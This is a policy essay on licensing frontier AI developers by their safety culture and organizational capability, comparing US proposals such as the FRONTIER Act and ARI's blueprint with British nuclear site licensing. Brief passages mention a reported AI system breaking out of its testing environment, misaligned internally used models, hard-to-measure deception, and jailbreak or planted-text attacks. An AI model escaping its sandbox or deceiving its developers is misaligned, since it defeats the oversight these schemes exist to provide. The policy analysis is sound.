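# Licensing frontier AI developers on their safety culture and organizational capability

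## What it means to license a developer and not only a model

A licence is legal permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Governments license banks, airlines and nuclear sites, and since 2023 politicians, researchers and companies have proposed licences for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under many of these proposals, a regulator would examine a new model and decide whether the company may release it. A licence could also depend on the company itself. The regulator would then assess whether its leaders and staff can keep its work safe, and whether an employee who sees a danger will report it, be heard and get it dealt with. British nuclear inspectors already ask such questions about the companies that run nuclear sites.

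### Licences and their weaker relatives

A legal authority decides whether to grant a licence before the activity starts. It can attach licence conditions, which are duties that bind the holder for as long as the licence lasts, and it can revoke the licence. Several similar arrangements lack one or more of these powers.

Registration is the easiest requirement to confuse with a licence, because the law may word it as a prohibition. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But a company can lift the ban itself by filing the statement and paying its share of the responsible office's running costs. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners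 and three people to contact. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Registration opened in November 2026 for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The filings give the state a list of developers and their owners, but not an assessment of whether any of them is fit to do the work.

A certificate is a competent body's statement that a product or an organization meets a published standard. Customers may insist on one, but a company can trade without it unless a law makes it compulsory. An audit is an outsider's examination that ends in a finding. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.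 The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor may well conclude that a company's controls are poor, but has no authority to stop the company.

Approval of a single product, such as a new drug, is a prior permission, and people often call it a licence. It differs from a licence to operate because it covers the product rather than the organization that develops it.

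### The run, the release and the company

An AI licence could cover a training run, a model's release, or the company itself. A company would apply for a training-run licence before starting the long computation that produces a model, so the regulator could examine only the plan and the people who made it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose licensing release. Every frontier model would need a licence based on audits by approved independent auditors, and the audits would count as approved after a set time. A company licence would last for a period that spans many models and the work between them.

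Suppose a developer dissolves its security team a month after releasing an approved model. If the law licenses only model releases, the regulator has no decision to make until the next model is ready. But if the developer itself holds a licence with a condition on security staffing, it breaches that condition as soon as it dissolves the team.

The three can be combined. A company licence could include hold points, which are stages the licensee may not pass without the regulator's permission. A large training run and a public release are obvious places for them. A regulator can therefore usually assess both the company and the model, and the dispute is over whether it should assess the company at all.

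### Safety culture and organizational capability

Licensing a developer means assessing the company's safety culture and organizational capability. Safety culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight an organization gives safety against competing goals. This wording follows the definition in *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), written for inspectors by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. ONR's definition has four elements, each of which affects the others.

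Underlying assumptions are what people take for granted, often because a way of working has succeeded for years. Staff rarely put them into words, and ONR considers them the hardest element to uncover. In an AI company, staff might assume that an announced launch date never moves. The value placed on safety shows most clearly under pressure. Workers who think their managers put production first are less likely to follow safety rules or take part in safety work. Structures and management systems include the organization chart, written procedures, informal power, and the rules for reward, promotion and discipline. Behavioural norms are the social rules that colleagues enforce on one another. They determine, for example, whether colleagues thank or snub someone who challenges an unsafe act.

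The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, uses an older definition that its advisory group on nuclear safety published in 1991, five years after the Chernobyl accident. It describes safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an overriding priority. ONR holds that many definitions, including this one, omit essential elements. This criticism has some basis, since the IAEA definition covers unspoken assumptions, pay schemes and lines of authority only under the broad term "characteristics". But it is clearer about how much attention an issue should get, since it ties attention to significance. For licensing, the practical difference is that the IAEA's definition describes a result, while ONR's gives an inspector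 four areas to examine, though neither sets a threshold for passing.

A company can also have a strong safety culture focused on the wrong hazard. ONR has found that organizations that are good at preventing ordinary workplace injuries may lack the culture needed to control a hazardous process. Similarly, an AI developer might be scrupulous about customers' privacy but careless about protecting its models from theft.

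Organizational capability means having the competent people, money, structure and authority needed to carry out an activity safely. British nuclear licensees have duties to maintain it, including a duty to provide adequate financial and human resources.

A developer can have organizational capability without a safety culture, or a safety culture without the capability. Suppose one company employs two hundred experienced safety researchers, funds them well and gives their head written authority to stop a release. Nobody has ever used that authority, and the last two people who argued for using it lost their projects soon afterwards, so their colleagues now keep their doubts to themselves. Suppose a second company has fifteen employees, any of whom would halt work over a worry and be glad when a colleague spoke up. None of them knows how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological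 weapon, or how to keep a foreign intelligence service out of the network. The small company can, at least in principle, hire people with the skills it lacks, but hiring won't fix the large company's culture, because new recruits will soon learn what happened to the last two objectors.

### The argument for judging the organization

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for "entity-based regulation" of frontier AI, which would focus on the large companies that develop it more than on particular models or uses. They do not argue for licences of any kind, but someone who wants licences based on safety culture can build on three of their premises.

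One premise of licensing developers is that tests of a model are incomplete. A tester examines a model in one setting for a limited time, and the developer may later connect it to other software, give it more computing power for each problem or run many copies together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable autonomous agent without any dangerous, non-public knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with some of that knowledge. Together, the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone. Researchers also disagree about how to measure properties such as a tendency to deceive, which are hardest to measure during training, when they would probably emerge. Testing is still useful, but a test that finds no problem leaves some doubt, and the public then depends on how the developer behaves.

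The next premise is that models change faster than rules. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later version added a minimum training cost of $100 million. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill. Part of o1's performance came from using more computation on each answer after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Training operations are also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to generate synthetic training data, runs that fail and restart, or everyday use of a model that keeps learning after release. Companies change more slowly than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative rule would cover any developer that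 spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development.

This second premise bears only on which companies a law should cover. A legislature could select companies by their spending and still require nothing beyond model tests.

The argument therefore depends more on the third premise, that some risks arise inside the company, before any release or apart from it. A foreign government may steal an algorithmic secret and use it to build powerful models. An insider may sabotage the systems that keep the company's work safe. Executives may quietly abolish a committee meant to restrain them. The company may also use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, write its successor or monitor the company's security. If that model is not aligned with its developer's aims, the fault can spread to whatever it builds or guards. Concern about events inside the laboratory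 now extends beyond scholars. In July 2026 Representative Erin Houchin said, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. A licence for public release would not cover any of these cases. A rule requiring tests before internal use would cover some of them, but not the theft or the abolished committee.

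Licensing developers on their culture and capability requires a fourth premise, that a regulator can judge these qualities well enough and that judging them makes companies safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not supply it. They describe possible duties ranging from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, with site licences and continuous inspection, without endorsing any of them. The first three premises show that something important lies outside the model, but they leave open whether an inspector could find it. That is an empirical question on which the nuclear industry has the longer record.

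### Judging the product and leaving management alone

Critics can answer that a regulator should judge the model and leave management to the company. The public is harmed by what a model does and has no stake in how its developer is run internally. Executives know more than outsiders about how to organize research, and two well-run companies may be organized very differently. A company can also dispute a test result with evidence, but an inspector's impression of its leadership is much harder to contest. And if a badly managed company produces a model that passes every test, it is not obvious what the state gains by refusing the company a license.

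Ball and Ramakrishnan reply by contrasting medicines with financial services. What a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory does not usually make that drug more dangerous, so regulators can reasonably attach their main requirements to the drug. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight, which is one reason American law places requirements on many financial firms themselves. A widely used AI system resembles a bank's product because its developer keeps changing it. The developer must also keep defending it against users who write prompts to bypass its safeguards and against hostile text planted in material it processes.

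I would put limits on the analogy in both directions.

Even drug regulation, the standard example of product regulation, covers some of how a company is managed, because regulators also inspect factories and quality controls. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Developers cannot recall or repair those copies, so these models are more like drugs that have left the factory, and their safety has to depend more on testing before release.

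Others would regulate how people use a model, rather than the model or the company that develops it. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can seldom detect a flaw introduced in training and may be the first people it harms. They also doubt that this approach is less burdensome. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

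One weakness of entity-based regulation is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, since banking and labour law already have tests for common control and there are few frontier companies to watch. Another weakness is that dangerous capabilities could spread to many developers behind the frontier. They think rules for the largest companies would still be necessary then but might not be adequate, and they admit to having no very good answer for the rest.

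As of December 2026, no American or EU law makes permission to develop frontier AI depend on a company's safety culture. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Bills pending in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The EU comes closest on culture with its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which includes a measure on promoting a "healthy risk culture", but developers may decline to sign the code and show in other ways that they comply with the law.

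## What published AI licensing proposals ask about the organization

Most proposals to license frontier AI date from 2023 and 2024. Instead of licensing developers, the main federal proposals of 2026 rely on published safety plans, outside audits or a general duty of care, and usually also let the government stop a dangerous model. Proposals from both periods devote far more text to models than to the companies that build them, but most still place some demands on the company. A company could meet some of these demands with paperwork alone, while others would require an outsider to find out whether its safety staff hold any real power.

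### Licences proposed in 2023 and 2024

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected self-regulation to fall short, and in *Frontier AI Regulation* they described two ways a government could enforce safety standards. A supervisory authority could find and punish developers that broke the standards, or the government could require a licence to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them. The paper's 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author necessarily agreed with every claim.

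At a minimum, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how well people can control it, bring in outside experts, follow a standard protocol for deciding on release, and respond to new information afterwards. Doing this well takes competent staff, but an authority applying these standards would check the company's work on the model rather than the people doing it. They also mention whistleblower protections as one of several ways to keep regulators informed. Informing regulators is different from internal challenge, in which people inside the company scrutinize safety decisions and are independent of those making them. Employees who go to the regulator have often already tried internal challenge and failed.

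In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an American AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants. This comes closer to licensing the company, because a programme has to keep running between models. But the framework did not explain how the body would tell a working programme from one that existed mainly in a manual.

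Other proposals would require permission for particular activities. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 under which a new federal agency would issue permits for the most dangerous AI systems. *A Narrow Path*, published the same year by the London-based campaign group ControlAI, proposed separate licences for training powerful models, running large computing facilities and putting approved models to new uses. S. 5616, a bill in the 118th U.S. Congress, would have set up an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and rented computing infrastructure. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

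Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a system modeled on drug and aircraft approval. A developer of the largest models would need the regulator's approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, and the regulator would base each decision on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Before training, there is no finished model to experiment on, so the regulator would probably have to judge the developer's plans and its ability to carry them out.

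*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, is the clearest exception to this focus on the product. It would require a company that wants to develop or deploy a high-risk system to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the company's activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Part of the evidence is technical and covers the model's outputs, internal workings and training. The rest is operational and covers areas such as information security, safety culture and the capacity to respond to an emergency.

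Because the company carries the burden of proof, a weak culture could count against it even if no test had found anything wrong with the model. Wasil and colleagues borrowed this approach from older hazardous industries, including nuclear power. They offer culture as an example of useful evidence but do not make a good culture a requirement for every applicant. A developer with strong technical evidence might therefore say very little in its application about how its managers treat bad news.

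### The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers

None of these proposals became law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to June 2026, reports that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. California's law, one of those that passed, lets large developers choose their own internal governance structures. It requires them to specify those structures, among other things, in a published safety plan, as Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* explains.

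The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) builds on the same kind of plan, which it calls a frontier AI framework. Developers would register, publish and undergo audits, but would not need a licence. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

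The duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. It must also publish a framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year.
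- A "very large" developer has passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period. It must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that assesses the company continuously and reports at least every six months.

A company enters a class only if it exceeds both the revenue and spending thresholds. A start-up that has spent several billion dollars on research but has almost no customers would therefore not need a framework or an audit, however capable its models are.

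Three provisions of the FRONTIER Act deal with how a developer is run. A large developer must explain in its framework the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out the framework. The annual auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for the framework. The verifier for a very large developer must assess whether the developer's governance policies and practices are adequate.

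An organization chart can show that a company has designated someone, but to verify that person's "empowerment," an auditor would need to interview colleagues and look at past disputes. The bill does give auditors access to personnel and records. For large developers, though, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own framework. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a commentary from another think tank, points out that only very large developers are judged on whether their internal safety practices are good enough.

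The bill would license only the verifiers. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that covers its methods and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier passed turns out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A developer's licence could contain similar conditions on staffing, independence and conduct.

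In the large company imagined earlier, the head of safety has written authority to stop a release, but the last two people who objected lost their projects. Under the bill, an auditor would find from the documents alone that a senior person was properly designated, but might learn by talking to staff that nobody had ever used the authority. If the company were very large, its verifier could report a material weakness and recommend changes. The company would then have fourteen days to describe its response, and the verifier would have seven more to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive the opinion, and the company would have to publish a summary of the verifier's report.

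After that, the company might well carry on with the same management. The FRONTIER Act penalizes a developer that breaks its own framework by up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. It also penalizes a very large developer that refuses to hire, admit or answer a verifier, but it sets no penalty for a poor culture itself. The Under Secretary's regulations must address when corrective action is mandatory, which might close some of this gap, depending on how they are written.

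A developer could lose permission to continue only on grounds that concern a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means roughly a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order 90 days, and either could be renewed on a new finding. Bad leadership might contribute to such a danger but would not by itself justify an order.

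The FRONTIER Act is weakest on whether employees can speak up. An earlier discussion draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed whistleblower protections in its table of contents. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the discussion forum LessWrong, says these protections covered the whole industry and gave employees rights they could not sign away, and it criticizes the sponsors for dropping them from the later bill. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public, including employees, report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but it does not stop employers from dismissing employees who do so.

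The bill would probably also prevent a state from creating its own developer licence. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in several areas, including rules on catastrophic risk that make certification, accreditation or "other approval" a condition of developing a model. A state that wanted to license developers on their safety culture would have to do so before Congress passed the bill, and might still lose the power to enforce its law afterwards.

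### A duty of care and standing examiners

Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. This power resembles a release licence, except that a company could release a model without permission unless the government objected.

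The senators had not published a text when Stan described the draft in September 2026, so any organizational criteria were unknown. They were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). How far the duty applies to a company's organization would depend on what counts as a reasonable step. A secretary might accept test results, or ask how many people work on safety and whom they report to.

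The talks had stalled by 29 September. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the committee's top Democrat published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

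*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would include government examiners in the oversight of each company it covers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover a start-up that has large models but few customers. Each developer would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards and name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing it.

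Under ARI's proposal, a dedicated federal team would examine each developer's safety practices, on the model of the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest American banks, and a separate group would test the models. ARI wants both because testers can find that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company has done nothing about it, while examiners can find that the company never ran the tests. Private verifiers might later help check whether a company follows its framework, but the government would always decide whether the framework is adequate. ARI doubts that a healthy market in private verification exists today and is unsure whether one will emerge.

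The blueprint also comes closer than any other 2026 proposal to setting a standard for organizational capability. Developers increasingly use AI to do their own research, and ARI would have them report every quarter on how well people still supervise it. The reports would cover whether humans can and do intervene before an AI system's output is used in further work, whether supervisors can properly assess the output given its volume and speed, and whether they have enough information and resources to verify the system's safety. Companies would also disclose what share of the autonomous output a human had examined. An examiner could check figures like these, and they would show whether a company has enough people in the right roles, at least for this one activity.

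ARI's blueprint would protect whistleblowers by statute, and a disclosure could trigger a special examination. The two researchers who lost their projects could therefore complain to an examiner with some protection. It is less clear whether the company would face a penalty. The blueprint requires frameworks to cover how the company evaluates each risk, at what point it must act and when it notifies the government. A federal standard would also have to cover the treatment of dissent before an examiner could find that the company had breached it.

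This scheme has no developer licence to withdraw either. Senior officials could halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

ARI and a coalition of other groups, including the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, asked for less in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026. They asked at least for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). They listed whistleblower protections only among other measures that deserve attention. If Congress enacted only the minimum, auditors would still depend largely on what managers and employees afraid to speak up chose to tell them.

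Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. OpenAI's appeared on 2 June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through it provision by provision. The main elements of OpenAI's blueprint are duties to evaluate models, publish transparency reports and undergo third-party audits, along with a gate on federal procurement.

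### How much of this concerns the organization

The table compares four early schemes for prior permission with three proposals from the current federal debate.

| Proposal | What is licensed | Who decides | Criteria for the organization | Evidence | Grounds for refusal or for stopping work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Deployment, possibly development | A government authority | Procedures for assessing and releasing models; whistleblower protection as a source of information | Risk assessments and outside scrutiny | The model's assessed risk |
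| Blumenthal and Hawley | Companies developing advanced models | An independent oversight body | Programmes for risk management, testing, data and incident reports | Registered information and audits | Implied failure to maintain the programmes |
| *Certified Safe* | Large training runs, then deployment | A regulator | Secondary to the safety of the product | Experiments on the model | Failure to demonstrate safety |
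| *Affirmative Safety* | High-risk development and deployment | A regulator that sets risk thresholds | Safety culture, information security and emergency response, as examples | A safety case | Failure to show that risks are below the thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act | Verifiers only; large developers register | Under Secretary for verifiers; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | Governance practices; empowered senior staff; no protection for whistleblowers | Framework, yearly audit, verifier's reports | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model |
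| Senate draft described by Stan | Nothing; the government may block a release | The government, subject to the federal courts | Unpublished; a duty of care | Possibly proof of reasonable steps | A model judged unsafe |
| ARI blueprint | Nothing | Federal examiners and officials, with court review of emergency orders | Named officer; human oversight of automated research; whistleblower protection | Framework, standing examination, quarterly reports | Present or imminent severe harm |

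*Affirmative Safety* is the only proposal that mentions safety culture by name. Two others, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint, address who leads on safety, but only the FRONTIER Act would have an auditor assess whether those leaders have been given power. Anderljung and colleagues, like the two senators, ask the organization only for procedures and programmes. Salvador's scheme depends mainly on product tests, and the Senate negotiators had agreed on too little to classify.

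None of the seven proposals requires a company to have an internal body that challenges safety decisions. The two that mention whistleblower protection rely on employees reporting problems to the government. A poor safety culture is not enough by itself to refuse or withdraw permission under any of the proposals, though under *Affirmative Safety* it could weaken an application enough for it to fail.

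### The reasons for stopping at documents and audits

Most of the reasons given in these proposals for limiting what the state may demand concern clarity and cost. Rep. Obernolte wants to give developers "clear rules of the road" without undermining American innovation, according to a statement from his office. Anderljung and colleagues worried about stifling innovation through overregulation, but also about moving too slowly as the technology advanced.

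ARI's worry is more immediate because, according to its blueprint, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. ARI wants to replace this with published standards, and it ties penalties and emergency orders to criteria in statute. Distrust of a company's culture would be an unwelcome reason to hold up a model after a period in which companies could not tell why the government had held up others.

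These are reasons for caution about discretion, but a regulator may still be able to assess an organization, and some of those who raise them assume that it can. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that any serious federal framework must include audits of developers' general safety practices, because standards achieve little if nobody confirms that companies follow them. The FRONTIER Act also depends on verifiers being able to tell adequate governance from inadequate.

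The act does not define the difference. It treats mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risks, a standard that gives a verifier little help in judging a chain of command or a pattern of ignored warnings. Each applicant for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods for assessing governance, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. Two verifiers could therefore get approval for different tests of good management, and a very large developer could choose either verifier.

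## How a British nuclear site licence works

British nuclear licensing also relies on the word "adequate", but a single public regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), decides what it means. The company that runs a nuclear site designs its own safety procedures. ONR judges whether they are good enough and can stop the work if they are not.

### The Act and the licence

Companies have needed a licence to install or operate nuclear reactors and most other kinds of nuclear plant in Britain since the early 1960s (ONR, *Licensing nuclear installations*, 2026). Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which now governs licensing, ONR can license only a corporate body, and the holder cannot transfer the licence, so a buyer does not acquire it with the plant. For example, Hinkley Point B, a closed power station, was due to pass from EDF to Nuclear Restoration Services on 1 October 2026,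 and ONR had to grant the new operator its own licence first (Thorne, *Nuclear Restoration Services taking over control of Hinkley B station*, 2026).

When ONR grants a licence, it must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. It can add, change or remove conditions later, and it must consider any comments on them from organizations that represent people with duties on the site, such as trade unions. The licence has no expiry date and can cover a site from construction to final clean-up.

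Breaking a licence condition is a crime. The company is guilty, and so is any person with duties on the site who committed the breach. In England, Wales and Scotland, the maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine, or both.

Nuclear licences normally carry the same 36 conditions, which ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) prints in full. The early conditions deal with the site, its records, incidents, training and emergencies. Conditions 14 and 15 require safety cases and periodic reviews of them. Conditions 19 to 22 cover building, commissioning and modifying plant, and most of the next nine cover its operation and maintenance. The last few deal with radioactive waste, decommissioning and, in condition 36, the company's money and staff.

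### "Make and implement adequate arrangements"

More than half of the conditions use this formula or a close variant. "Arrangements" are the company's own procedures, which it must both write and follow. Condition 7, on incidents, is typical.

Under condition 7, the licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements to notify, record, investigate and report incidents on the site. These arrangements must cover the incidents that other conditions mention, any that ONR specifies and any others that the licensee considers necessary. The condition does not define a serious incident, specify who investigates or set a deadline.

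The company has to decide how to fill these gaps. For example, it might require anyone who notices a fault to log it before the end of the shift, a panel of engineers to grade each entry within two days, and someone from another department to investigate the worst ones. ONR can ask to approve any part of the procedure, and the company then needs ONR's agreement to change that part.

An inspector would check a sample of the company's work rather than all of it. Reading the procedure would show whether it was adequate on paper, and comparing a few dozen log entries with what staff did about them would show whether the company had implemented it. ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, its guide for inspectors who find a shortfall, gives examples for condition 7:

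- Inconsistent grading of incidents is a minor failing, and the inspector would normally start with advice.
- Repeated failure to grade incidents adequately, or poor investigation of serious ones, makes the arrangements inadequate. The usual response is an enforcement letter.
- If the company has no reporting process, or ignores its process on a large scale, the arrangements are absent. The inspector would then normally turn to a formal notice, a direction or another power under the licence.

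These examples narrow the inspector's discretion, but it remains considerable. The guide does not specify how many bad investigations count as repeated failure, and two inspectors could reasonably grade the same records differently.

A prescriptive rule is easier to apply. Condition 13 requires every licensee to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members to advise it on safety, and an inspector can check the number by counting. Parliament or ONR could have written condition 7 the same way, for example by requiring a report within 24 hours of any leak above a certain volume. The company would then know exactly what to do, but it could comply while ignoring a series of smaller leaks that pointed to a failing pipe.

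The same standard conditions apply to power reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and a naval dockyard. A detailed rule that suited one would often be useless or harmful at another, and the people who run a plant usually know more than the regulator about how it might fail. The formula requires licensees to work out what their own site needs and defend the answer. According to ONR's enforcement policy (ONR, 2020), the licensee must meet the goals, and the conditions do not relieve it of responsibility for nuclear safety. A company that overlooked a hazard can't excuse itself by saying no rule mentioned it.

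In return, the company bears some uncertainty about what will satisfy the inspector. ONR reduces this uncertainty by publishing guidance and by relying on "relevant good practice", meaning established standards and methods for controlling a given kind of risk. Its sources range from official codes to common industry practice in Britain and abroad. A new ONR policy emphasizes that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept and is not prescribed by law (Wangmo, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). The guidance also changes. ONR has been revising the principles its inspectors use to assess safety cases and planned to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for*, 2026).

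This uncertainty probably encourages companies to write too much. In November 2025, a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister found that British nuclear regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown longer and more complex. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo reported that by the end of September, the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only ten.

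### ONR's six powers

The conditions also give ONR six powers to intervene in what a licensee does. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) calls them primary powers because they are based on the Act itself. A licensee that does not comply when ONR uses one commits an offence.

| Power | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Lets the licensee start an activity or move to its next stage | Starting the next stage of building a plant (condition 19) |
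| Approval | Accepts a document, which the licensee may not then change without further approval | Part of the incident procedure (condition 7) |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to do something or to stop | Shutting down any plant, operation or process (condition 31) |
| Specification | Identifies what a general duty will apply to | Choosing which stages of a modification need consent (condition 22) |
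| Agreement | Accepts a departure from an existing limit | Letting a plant run longer before its maintenance shutdown (condition 30) |
| Notification | Gives formal notice that triggers a duty | Requiring a plant's safety case before it may operate (condition 21) |

ONR often combines these powers. To control a risky modification, it can specify a stage at which the licensee must stop until ONR consents to further work. If something goes wrong before then, ONR can direct the licensee to halt.

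### Hold points

Such a stage is called a hold point. On a new site, ONR typically sets one before the company pours the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety. It sets others before commissioning, which includes bringing nuclear fuel onto the site, and before operation, which for a reactor begins when it first sustains a chain reaction.

Pouring concrete exposes nobody to radiation, but ONR sets the first hold point at this stage because early work can rule out safer options. Once a company has built a thick wall in the wrong place, it can argue that moving the wall would cost more than the extra safety is worth. A regulator that waited for the fuel to arrive would have to weigh that argument after the wall had been built.

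To pass a hold point, the company prepares a safety case for the next stage and puts it through internal review, usually including the nuclear safety committee. ONR generally waits for this review to finish before it formally considers the case. Specialist inspectors then assess the case, and may visit the site to check whether it is ready. The lead inspector records the reasons for the decision in a report. ONR typically tells companies to allow three months, though a large or poor submission can take longer.

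ONR does not need to use a primary power for most hold points. A licensee can write into its own procedures that it will wait for ONR's agreement before certain kinds of work, and ONR can then release a minor hold point by email or in the minutes of a meeting. The powers that these procedures give ONR are called "derived powers" and have no statutory force. If a licensee ignores one, ONR can use its primary powers.

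The company's procedures also determine much of what ONR sees. The company sorts proposed changes by their importance to safety, and ONR concentrates on the highest category. The company can normally make the least important changes without asking ONR. This saves effort on both sides, but a company could put a change in too low a category, or split a large project into small pieces that each look harmless. ONR warns its inspectors about both and suggests that they occasionally check low-category work on large projects. The arrangement depends on the company classifying its work honestly, which is one reason ONR takes an interest in how the company is run.

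### Granting a licence before the plant's safety case is complete

Because the hold points come later, ONR can license a company well before construction. The applicant must satisfy ONR that it has adequate organizational capability and adequate arrangements for managing safety on the site and complying with the licence, and that the site is suitable. It does not need a pre-construction safety report, the detailed case for building this particular plant on this site, until just before safety-related construction starts.

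ONR will not license a new nuclear power station unless the design meets British standards, and it offers a separate review of reactor designs that a developer can complete before applying. The company can postpone the full argument that it can build the plant safely, but it must already have an organization fit to make that argument. ONR does let some of the 36 sets of arrangements follow later.

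ONR sees an advantage in granting the licence early, because from then on the company has to develop its safety case under procedures that ONR can inspect and enforce. An applicant with an excellent reactor design but nobody competent to oversee its contractors should therefore expect ONR to ask for improvements, and to refuse the licence if the applicant doesn't make them.

### From advice to revocation

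ONR says that there is no hierarchy among its powers to respond to a breach and that it can prosecute without warning. Inspectors still work out a starting level for the response. They consider how bad the consequences could be and how weak the company's controls are, and then how clear the standard was.

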